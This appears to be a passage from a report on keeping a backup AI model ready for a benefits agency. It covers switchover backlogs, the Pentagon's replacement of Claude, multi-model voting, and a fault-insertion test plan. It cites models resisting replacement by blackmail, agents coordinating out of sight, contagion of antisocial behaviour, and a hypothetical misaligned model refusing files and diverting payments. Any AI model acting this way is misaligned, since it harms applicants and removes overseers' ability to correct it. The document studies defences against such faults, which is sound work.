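B can take over 70% of the files. The agency could raise this to 80% without a better model by approving B for tax records and connecting it to them. Joint applications require a better model or clearer rules.

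### The backlog after Model A stops

Suppose switching to B takes three days and staff can decide 500 files a day. During the switch, 9,500 of each day's 10,000 files go undecided, so the backlog reaches 28,500. B then takes 7,000 files a day, which leaves 3,000 for staff, who can still decide only 500. The backlog therefore grows by 2,500 a day and reaches 96,000 by the end of day 30.

| Arrangement | Backlog after 3 days | Backlog after 30 days |
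|---|---|---|
| Three-day switch, B decides 70% of files | 28,500 | 96,000 |
| One-day switch, B decides 70% | 14,500 | 82,000 |
| Three-day switch, B decides 80% | 28,500 | 69,000 |
| Three-day switch, B decides 70%, 63 more caseworkers from day 4 | 28,500 | about 28,000 |

A faster switch to B helps once, by letting B decide 14,000 files that would otherwise have waited. Connecting B to the tax records keeps 1,000 files out of the backlog every day, so by day 17 it has helped as much as the faster switch, and after that it helps more. The agency should therefore work on switching faster if it expects short outages, and on connecting B to the tax records if it expects to lose A for good. Without more staff, B would have to decide 95% of the files to stop the backlog from growing.

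These figures assume that B only keeps up with new files. If the agency has reserved enough capacity for B to process 10,000 files a day, B could also clear the roughly 20,000 waiting files it can handle, which would take about a week. The files that B can't handle would still pile up.

Putting urgent cases first reduces the harm from the backlog, though not its size. If 5% of applicants are about to lose their homes or have no money for food, staff could decide all 500 of those files each day during the switch. Once B is running, staff would need to handle only about 150 urgent files a day and could spend the rest of their time on the oldest cases.

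### Preparation and rehearsal

The agency can do most of the work before anything goes wrong. The order of the steps matters because later ones depend on earlier ones and approvals can take months.

1. List everything that A does, including jobs nobody formally gave it. Caseworkers may have started using A to summarise long medical reports, for example.
2. Set a minimum standard for each job, and decide which jobs can stop for a while. The agency could probably manage without A's monthly statistics.
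3. Test B on old files of each kind, including files that A got wrong, since the two models may share a fault.
4. Get legal and security approval for every kind of data B would use.
5. Build B's connections and keep them working. Store the eligibility rules, instructions and test files in a form that any model can use, outside the tools of A's supplier.
6. Reserve computing capacity with B's developer.
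7. Train caseworkers on B's typical mistakes, and on deciding files without any model.
8. Name the person who can order the switch, a deputy, and the signals that would justify it.
9. Rehearse the switch, and repeat the rehearsal whenever either model changes.

The three-day switch might go as follows. On the first day, the agency stops sending files to A, returns half-finished ones to the queue and gives the urgent ones to staff. On the second, engineers run B on files that staff have already decided and check that its decisions reach the right systems. On the third, B decides 100 new files, and experienced caseworkers check every decision before the letters go out. If the results meet the minimum standard, B takes its full share on the fourth day.

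A rehearsal should actually cut A off, because otherwise people and programs may keep using it unnoticed. The agency could do this in one office for a few days, with enough staff available to decide that office's files. The agency should time each step and have caseworkers decide a sample of B's files without seeing B's answers.

Many of the problems will have little to do with the model. B's password may have expired, or the program that prints letters may accept only A's reason codes. If the switch takes five days because the one person who can sign the data approval is on holiday, a real withdrawal would leave another 14,000 files waiting. Naming a second signatory would easily prevent that delay.

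### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The US Department of Defense went through this kind of replacement in 2026, when it stopped using Anthropic's Claude. It already had alternatives on paper, because it had chosen Google, OpenAI and xAI alongside Anthropic in July 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

On classified networks, however, the Pentagon depended on Claude. Anthropic had cleared the security requirements in late 2024, and until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run there, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Claude was also part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting.

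The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, with a six-month phase-out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth announced Anthropic would keep providing its services in the meantime, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. A 6 March memo gave military leaders 180 days to remove the products, CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports.

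#### How long people expected it to take

Early estimates ranged from minutes to a year and a half, partly because people were estimating different things.

| Task | Estimate in early 2026 | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Installing another model | "Simple" | A source close to Palantir |
| Starting the transition | More than a month | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer |
| Recertifying systems that ran on Claude | Months | An IT contractor |
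| Certifying a replacement system | 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security |

Scientific American quotes the Palantir source, and Stanley's estimate comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The two certification figures are from a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Certification was a separate obstacle because even a capable model needs security approval before it can be used on a classified system. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) also attributes the delay more to retraining tools and rebuilding connections than to buying a new model.

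Staff habits also slowed the change. According to Air Force Times, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Others delayed replacing Claude because they were still building workflows of automated tasks with it. The head of information technology at one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. Those who delayed had some reason to wait while the courts considered the case. A judge struck down one of two legal designations in August, but an appeals court upheld the other on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

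#### The replacements

OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the February order. But more than three months later, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

The department also expanded GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok became available there on 31 August, after Google's Gemini. They were approved for sensitive but unclassified data, which didn't qualify them to take over Claude's classified work.

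By July, the department's target for removing Anthropic's products had changed to the end of September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" had moved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports the remark but doesn't say what Michael was counting. If he was counting systems, the last 10% could have included the hardest ones to move.

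On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story that Prensa Libre also ran as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The change took a little over seven months, which was more than a month past the original deadline but much less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders expected for certification. It's unclear whether that estimate was too pessimistic or the department sped up its approvals.

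#### When Maven moved

Michael also said that all work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago". But several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's reporting.

Both could be true if Maven moved over the summer and Claude stayed in use on other classified systems. But the BBC described Maven as the system through which the military used Claude to analyse intelligence, which fits poorly with a move completed months earlier. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with "no operational impact", in the words of *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026), but he gave no date for the change. Palantir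 sells the ability to switch models, and Michael had led the talks with Anthropic, so both had an interest in describing a smooth transition.

The agency could avoid this kind of uncertainty by logging which model handled each file. It would then know when A decided its last application without relying on what the project's managers believed.

#### Whether the replacements were good enough

Users disagreed about the replacements. In the spring, one contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. The models may have improved in between, and neither the contractor nor Michael offered measurements.

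Another official told Vincent about spending 20 minutes at home with Claude on work that would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing connections to other software rather than the replacement models. GenAI.mil gave users no way to build agents, call a model from their own programs or use one inside their email. A capable model can therefore be a poor substitute if it isn't connected to the tools that made the old one useful.

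People also have to learn how the new model fails. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that staff might at first trust the new model too much. They would be checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

Michael said it was a mistake, regardless of the dispute, that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", because any single model could fall behind its rivals. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Lockheed Martin, a large military contractor, expected little disruption because it did not depend on a single supplier. Lockheed made this forecast in the first week, so it's weak evidence that having several suppliers worked.

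The department now has several models but may depend more on the platform that connects them. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). If Maven failed, staff would also lose access to any second model they could reach only through Maven.

#### What the case does not test

The Pentagon's experience shows that a large organisation can replace a deeply embedded model in months, but two conditions made the change easier. The Pentagon replaced Claude because of a dispute over contract terms, so nobody had to find out whether Claude was misaligned or whether its replacements had the same fault. Claude also kept working throughout, so the department could move one system at a time and switch back to Claude if something broke.

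The agency's backlog calculation assumes that A stops on the first day. If A could safely keep working until B was ready, the initial backlog of 28,500 files would not build up.

One part of the case does resemble a shared fault. The department objected to Anthropic's limits on use, and OpenAI then added its own limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to 吳, critics considered these looser than the ones Anthropic had wanted. The department could compare the two companies' limits by reading their contracts, but comparing their models for a hidden tendency would have been much harder.

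### Sudden losses and required exit plans

Customers don't always get six months. Late on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled all access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar it from giving foreigners access (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Customers inside the United States lost access too.

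An agency outside the United States has reason to be careful about using two American models as backups for each other, because the US government could cut off access to both. An open model on the agency's own computers would keep working, even if it handled fewer file types.

Ordinary outages can also affect several developers at once. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, kept many users from reaching ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. An agency that reached A and B through the same network company could lose both in such an outage, however different the models were. If the outage lasts only a few hours, waiting may be better than starting a three-day switch. The agency needs to decide in advance how long to wait.

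Some organisations must by law plan for losing a supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. When a technology service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a documented exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. Its contract must also require the old supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

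DORA is a useful model for the agency even if the law doesn't apply to it. It requires plans to be tested, and its reasons for leaving a supplier include a decline in quality as well as the supplier's failure. But a transition period helps only if the old service is safe to use. If the agency has just found a dangerous tendency in A, it may not want to use A for another day, even if the contract entitles it to a transition period.

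### When misalignment is the reason for switching

If the agency is moving to a cheaper supplier, it can start B first and stop A once B works. If A may be harmful, the agency may have to stop A first and accept the backlog.

Suppose they are confident that A goes wrong only on files with a missing document, and 1,000 files a day lack one. The agency could send those to staff and leave the other 9,000 to A for three more days. Staff can decide 500 a day, so the backlog would reach 1,500, compared with 28,500 if A stopped completely. If A has been sending money to an unknown account, the agency can't tell which files are safe to leave to A and should stop it completely.

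In that case, engineers should remove A's access to payments and records before anyone discusses the withdrawal in messages that A can read. The models in the 2025 blackmail experiments learned from emails that they were going to be replaced, and the precaution takes almost no effort. The engineers should also save A's logs first.

A misaligned model shouldn't help with its own replacement either. In an ordinary change of supplier, it would be convenient to have A write B's instructions or explain its own workflows. But if A included an instruction to refuse incomplete files, B would refuse them by following its instructions correctly.

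The agency also needs to test B for the same fault before B takes over. If B repeats most of A's wrongful refusals, the agency can still use it for part of the work, for example by letting it approve applications and sending every refusal over a missing document to a caseworker. This gives staff more work and protects applicants only against a fault the agency already knows about.

### What the withdrawn model leaves behind

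Withdrawing A stops it from making new decisions, but other systems may still depend on work it did earlier.

| What remains | How it could continue A's fault | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and workflows that A wrote | A sorting program puts incomplete files in the queue for refusal | Review them, starting with those that affect decisions or payments |
| Summaries, notes and past decisions | B reads A's note that an applicant "failed to supply a payslip" | Mark the notes as A's and give B the original documents |
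| Models trained on A's outputs | A model that ranks files by urgency has learned to put incomplete ones last | Retrain it on caseworkers' decisions, or stop using it |
| Accounts and scheduled tasks | A program that A set up still changes records every night | Close the accounts and stop the tasks |

According to Air Force Times, developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build prompts and workflows for the Pentagon's Maven system, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Staff who put off the switch away from Claude by building more workflows with it were adding to what someone would later have to replace.

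Finding every use of the old model was a separate task. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors in July to search their systems for Anthropic's products, report what they found by 1 August and remove them by 1 September, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The order covered "all products and services provided by Anthropic", which doesn't clearly include code that a contractor had written with Claude's help. Leaving such code in place may be harmless in a dispute over contract terms, but if the department had suspected Claude of planting security flaws, that code would have been one of the first things to examine.

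Reviewing what A wrote takes time. Suppose it wrote 200 small programs for the agency and an engineer can check four a day. Checking them all would take 50 working days, but checking only the 20 that can change a decision or a payment would take five. The engineer could still miss a well-hidden flaw, so it may be safer to have people rewrite those 20 from the original requirements.

Stored notes are easier to overlook because they look like ordinary records. Suppose 3,000 of the day's files come from repeat applicants and contain summaries by A. If B relies on the summaries, it may refuse people for missing documents even though it has no such tendency itself. The agency can test this by giving B 100 of these files twice, once with A's summary and once without. If B refuses more of the files when the summary is included, the agency should remove the summaries before B takes over. Otherwise,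 an exit plan that moves all the old data to the new supplier, as DORA's rules on transferring data intact might encourage, would transfer the problem too.

Models trained on A's outputs are the hardest of these remnants to clean up. Deleting A's wrongful refusals from the training data may not be enough if the models share A's base model, because subliminal learning can pass on A's traits through the remaining data. The agency can avoid this by training on decisions that caseworkers made without A's help, if it has kept enough of them.

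All of this depends on being able to tell A's work from everyone else's. From the first day it uses A, the agency should therefore label every program, note and decision with the model and version that produced it, because it may be impossible to reconstruct those labels later.

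## Using the same models for both purposes

An agency that pays for Model B as a spare has good reasons to use it as a check too. If B reads every live file, its data connections and approvals stay current, caseworkers learn its typical mistakes, and settled disagreements between the models show which kinds of file B handles well. But a good replacement works the way A does, so that the letters, queues and reason codes that depend on A don't have to change, whereas a good check must be free to differ from A, because it can only expose faults in A that it doesn't share.

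Suppose the agency's engineers adjust B's instructions until it matches A on 99.9% of old files. The switchover would be easy, but B would repeat most of A's mistakes. The engineers should instead adjust B to match caseworkers' decisions and accept any remaining differences from A.

### What to agree on and what to keep different

Much of the conflict disappears if the agency standardises the job rather than the models. Both models can receive files in the same format, apply the same eligibility rules, choose from the same list of reason codes and answer within the same time limit. B can then replace A without changes to the rest of the system. The developers, base models, training data and training methods can still differ.

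Some of the conflict remains. An unclear rule can mislead both models, and so can a shared program that prepares their files. If the program that turns scanned documents into text drops the second page of every payslip, A and B will agree that the page is missing.

The best check may also be too different from A to replace it. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends checking AI systems by different methods, including human review and rule-based programs, and accepts that diversity may reduce consistency or efficiency. A short program that looks up whether the agency already has a payslip shares almost no faults with A. It could catch wrongful refusals over payslips, but it couldn't decide an application.

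### Wrong decisions and stopped work

Suppose each model is wrong on 1% of yes-or-no decisions and unavailable 0.1% of the time, and all errors and outages are independent. If models A and B must agree, the system makes a wrong decision only when both are wrong, with probability 0.01², or 0.01%. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%. If two out of three models must agree, the probability of a wrong decision is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

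| Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Stopped by disagreement | Stopped by outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decides, with B as a spare | 1% | Never | 0.0001% (32 seconds a year) |
| A and B must agree | 0.01% | 1.98% | 0.2% (17.5 hours a year) |
| Two of A, B and C must agree | 0.03% | 0.006% | 0.0003% (95 seconds a year) |

With three models, a disagreement can stop a decision only while one model is down and the other two split.

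A disagreement between A and B stops only one file, and about five caseworkers could settle the 198 disagreements expected each day. But if A and B must agree, an outage in either halts all the work, so the agency would lose about twice as many hours as it would with A alone. It can avoid this by letting one model decide unchecked while the other is down. Wrong decisions would rise only from 0.01% to 0.012%, and outages would halt the work for 32 seconds a year. The agency should still require both models to agree on decisions it can't reverse, because otherwise anyone able to take B offline could remove the check.

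Shared faults make a much bigger difference. Suppose a tenth of each model's errors have a common cause, so that all the models are wrong together on 0.1% of decisions. A alone is still wrong on 1%. A and B are both wrong on about 0.11%, eleven times as often as they would be with independent errors, and at least two of the three models are wrong on about 0.12%. Adding the third model therefore barely reduces accuracy and still prevents nearly all the stops. A tenth may be optimistic. If the models' errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's nine judges, A and B would both be wrong on about 0.4% of decisions.

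The right voting rule also depends on which mistake does more harm. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a program was correct. They varied the number of approvals a committee needed. Choosing that number based on the harm from wrong approvals and wrong refusals reduced the total harm from errors by about 13% compared with a simple majority, even when the calculation assumed that the models made errors independently. Allowing for the measured correlations brought the reduction to 16%. Asking one model three times and taking the majority barely helped, because the model repeated its mistakes.

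These figures are for ordinary mistakes. Suppose A becomes misaligned and its error rate rises to 5%, while B and C stay at 1% and err independently.

- If B is only a spare, 5% of decisions are wrong.
- If A and B must agree, only 0.05% are wrong, and disputes triple to about 6% of files, which should prompt an investigation.
- If two out of three must agree, 0.11% are wrong, and the work continues as if nothing had happened.

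A majority vote can therefore correct a fault and also hide it, so the agency has to record every outvoted decision and track how often A is in the minority.

### Losing the check when B takes over

Suppose A and B have had to agree on each decision, and the agency withdraws A because it is misaligned. B then works unchecked. Wrong decisions rise from about one a day to 100 a day, just after the agency has learned that a model it trusted had a hidden fault. If B has a different hidden fault, the agency can no longer find it by comparing B's answers with A's.

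The check is gone until the agency adds a third model. If Model C is already running, the agency keeps some protection after losing A:

| Models left | Arrangement | Wrong decisions | Disputes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Two of three must agree | 0.03% | Fewer than one |
| B and C | Both must agree | 0.01% | 198 |
| B | B decides alone | 1% | None |

Removing A reduces wrong decisions because B and C must then agree on every case, but the agency needs about five more caseworkers to resolve their disagreements. The table assumes that the models' errors are independent. The agency should choose a C that differs from B as well as from A, because if B and C share a base model, they will check each other poorly once A is removed.

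If the agency has no Model C, it can limit what B decides alone. Caseworkers could approve every large payment and review 100 random decisions a day. If B is wrong on 1% of files, they would find about one mistake a day. Over a few months, the random reviews would be enough to estimate B's error rate, but they would protect very few applicants.

### Four identical computers and one that differed

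NASA faced similar choices with the Space Shuttle, which depended on computers for flight control. According to *Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988), the Shuttle carried five identical IBM computers. During ascent and descent, four of them ran the same software and sent commands to the actuators that moved the control surfaces. If one failed, the commands from the other three physically outvoted it, and the crew could then remove it from the set. On the first landing test, a computer failed just as the test vehicle separated from its carrier aircraft, but the vehicle still landed safely.

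A programming mistake, however, could have made all four computers fail at once. Testing every possible combination of branches in the software would have taken more than 10,000 years. NASA therefore gave the fifth computer separately written software, which Chevers describes in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*. In a companion paper, Humphrey and Price explain that NASA considered having an isolated team duplicate the whole program but thought this too expensive. It instead chose a simpler program written by a contractor in another location. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the backup covered only the critical phases of a mission.

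| Part | Fault it covered | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Four computers with the same software | Breakdown of a computer | The actuators outvoted it, and the crew could remove it |
| Fifth computer with separate software | A software fault common to all four | The crew pressed a button to switch |

An early proposal would have made the switch to a backup automatic. The designers abandoned it because a software fault could have triggered the switch too soon.

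Pressing the button transferred control to a single computer, according to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, so the crew could no longer have relied on a vote between computers. Checking also became weaker as the four main computers dropped out. *Redundancy management technique for Space Shuttle computers* describes a requirement to detect every failure in flight-critical functions while more than two were running. With only two, the designers aimed to detect as many failures as limited memory and processing time allowed. On the first few flights, NASA carried a sixth computer to restore the main set after a failure. Model C would let the agency restore its own main set in the same way.

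NASA also restricted contact between the two systems. The backup sent no data to the main computers. It took from them only what it needed to stay synchronized, and it compared the copies it received before using them. But to save money, the engineers reused data from the main system when they tested the backup. Chevers writes that in one test, the two systems' results matched closely but were both wrong. The mistake would have had little effect on a flight, but the engineers did more independent analysis afterwards.

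The backup caused problems of its own. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the scheduled first launch, the crew and technicians could not synchronize the backup with the main system when they started it (Garman, 1981, *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*). The cause was a timing error in the main system, so the backup exposed a fault as well as delaying the launch. Garman later told Tomayko that "we probably did more damage to the system as a whole" by adding the backup. One reason was that the main system's developers no longer felt solely responsible for the crew's survival. When Chevers wrote, the backup had never had to take over in flight, so its record doesn't show how well it would have worked.

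The comparison with AI models is useful but limited. Shuttle computers running the same software on the same data should have produced the same commands, so a difference indicated a breakdown. Two AI models may disagree on hundreds of files a day even when both are sound. The Shuttle's crew could expect warnings or a loss of control if the main software failed badly, but the agency's work may keep running smoothly under a misaligned model. An AI model may also change its answer after reading another's, whereas backup flight software can't be persuaded.

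### Models that read each other's work

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how much independence models lose by communicating. They used groups of three copies of one small open model and repeated the experiment with three different models. In some groups, the copies read one another's answers and revised their own. In others, each copy reconsidered its answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the other copies' answers.

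After twelve rounds on questions they had initially disagreed on, the copies that communicated were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for those that worked alone. In three-round runs, communication made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common, but improved accuracy by at most about one point over a vote on the first answers.

Many of the changes happened before a copy had written any reasoning, which Batra and colleagues found by making the copies answer at that point. When a copy changed its answer during discussion, this early answer already matched the new one in 49% to 65% of cases, compared with 13% to 35% when it worked alone. A caseworker who reads B's explanation after B has seen A's answer may therefore be reading a justification for a copied decision.

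Growing agreement can also make a group look more reliable than it is. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), teams of five agents estimated quantities and revised their estimates after reading one another's. The spread of their estimates fell by 93%, but the team's final error was only 2.1% lower than a single agent's.

Mixing models doesn't reliably prevent debate from making a group's answers less accurate or less varied. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested teams of ten agents, half running Llama and half Ministral. Their accuracy started at 73.5%, fell to 65.5% when they debated, and rose to 85.0% when each agent corrected its own work instead. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn and Satija, 2025) found that models often abandoned correct answers after reading others' reasoning, and that groups could lose accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered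 weaker ones. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), five models from different families produced higher-quality but less varied work when they debated than when they voted.

Most of these experiments used small models, and larger ones may be harder to sway. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier work in which small models were the most credulous. But Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, found large differences among powerful models. They gave agents opposing opinions on a policy issue. In all five models tested without discussion, every agent kept its side for 20 rounds. With discussion, GPT-4.1 agents stayed in opposing groups and Claude Sonnet 5 agents partly did, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents did not. An opinion assigned by an experimenter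 may be easier to give up than a model's own judgement, so the agency would have to test its own pair.

#### What the Claude agents did

Models may pick up each other's behaviour as well as their answers. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), models with ordinary instructions became more antisocial after playing games with other models, and repeating their instructions often made this worse.

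A better-known example comes from a simulated town. Euronews (2026) reported that Claude agents were peaceful in a society of their own but contributed to crime when they lived among other models. Emergence AI, which ran the experiment, had put it more strongly in its announcement, *Emergence World*, writing that the Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft".

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five towns for up to 15 days, each starting with ten agents that could talk, vote, trade, steal, punch and set fires. Four towns used one model each. The fifth had two Claude agents, three Gemini, three Grok and two GPT-5-mini.

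| Model | Violations per 100 actions in its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions. One agent committed all three, two of which were thefts. These counts cover punches, thefts and arson, so they can't confirm the claim about intimidation. The Claude agents in the mixed town did better on deception than those in the all-Claude town. Akkil and colleagues confirmed no deceptions by them, compared with 18 in the all-Claude town, mostly by agents who begged for credits while hiding their own.

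Three acts by one agent are weak evidence that other models corrupted Claude. Grok's improvement was the largest change, but even that is hard to interpret because every agent in the all-Grok town died within about four days. The published figures come from one run of each town, and the researchers make no causal claims.

#### Whether they still count as separate checks

A change in either direction would matter to the agency. If B behaves differently after reading A's work, testing B alone won't show how it will behave when checking that work. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel et al., 2026) treats the loss of independence among communicating models as a safety failure in itself.

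Once models communicate, only the answers they gave beforehand count as separate checks. A and B can still exchange arguments to help a caseworker, as long as the agency has stored their first answers and uses those to flag disputes and measure agreement. If they agree only after a discussion, the agency should treat that agreement as little more than one opinion.

The agency also has to close indirect ways for the models to communicate, such as notes in a case file or shared memory. Gradient Institute reports that AI agents in training and testing at leading developers, each meant to work alone, found one another and began coordinating through whatever means were available. B should therefore use a copy of the file made before A worked on it, and neither model should be able to write anywhere the other can read.

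### A test plan

An evaluation of an arrangement like this should test the models, the comparison program and the caseworkers together. The most direct method is to insert faults into work where the right answer is known. Li and Hai planted an arithmetic mistake in half of 400 maths solutions and a bug in 157 of 357 programs. They confirmed that each program with a planted bug then failed an official test.

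1. **Insert known faults.** Experienced caseworkers write 200 imaginary applications and agree on the right decisions. Engineers then replace A's answers with harmful ones before the comparison program receives them, without telling B or the caseworkers who handle the disputes. The faults should include wrongful refusals, letters that omit the right to appeal and payments to unknown accounts. The engineers block all letters and payments for these files.

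2. **Insert the same fault in both models' answers.** The comparison program can't flag these cases, so they test whether the random checks of agreed decisions catch shared faults.

3. **Count how many of the first 200 faults survive each stage.** The results might look like this:

| Stage | Faults that reach it | What a large drop would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers insert the fault | 200 | |
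| The program flags it | 160 | B shares the fault, or the program doesn't compare the affected output |
| A caseworker reads it before it takes effect | 144 | The agency has too many alarms or too few staff |
| The caseworker settles it correctly | 126 | The rules are unclear, or the caseworker lacks evidence |

4. **Rehearse the switchover.** The engineers should cut A off at an awkward moment, with half-finished files and some misleading notes from A still in the system. NASA's engineers realised that the Shuttle's backup would take over only after a serious failure, so they devised 37 extra test runs for abnormal conditions. The agency's rehearsal should end when another model is checking B, not when B makes its first decision, and the agency should record how long B worked unchecked.

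5. **Repeat the tests after each model update.** The same applies to changes in the rules or the comparison program. NASA had planned to remove the Shuttle's backup after the test flights. It kept the backup because software errors continued to appear as the main program changed, and they tapered off slowly even when changes were few.

In this example, the agency stops 126 of the 200 faults, or 63%, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A better Model B could help with the 40 faults that the program missed, but not with the 34 that it flagged and the caseworkers failed to stop. The test covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to insert, so the agency should add new kinds whenever an appeal or review reveals a different mistake.

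Li and Hai used half their cases to choose a voting rule and the other half to test it, and the agency should do the same. It should also keep the test files away from the models' developers, who might otherwise train on them.

If the program flags 155 faults after an update instead of 160, chance could explain the difference. If it flags only 130, the agency should go back to the previous version, or send more decisions to caseworkers if the developer has withdrawn that version. Developers may also change a model without notice, so the agency should run 20 of the test files every week.
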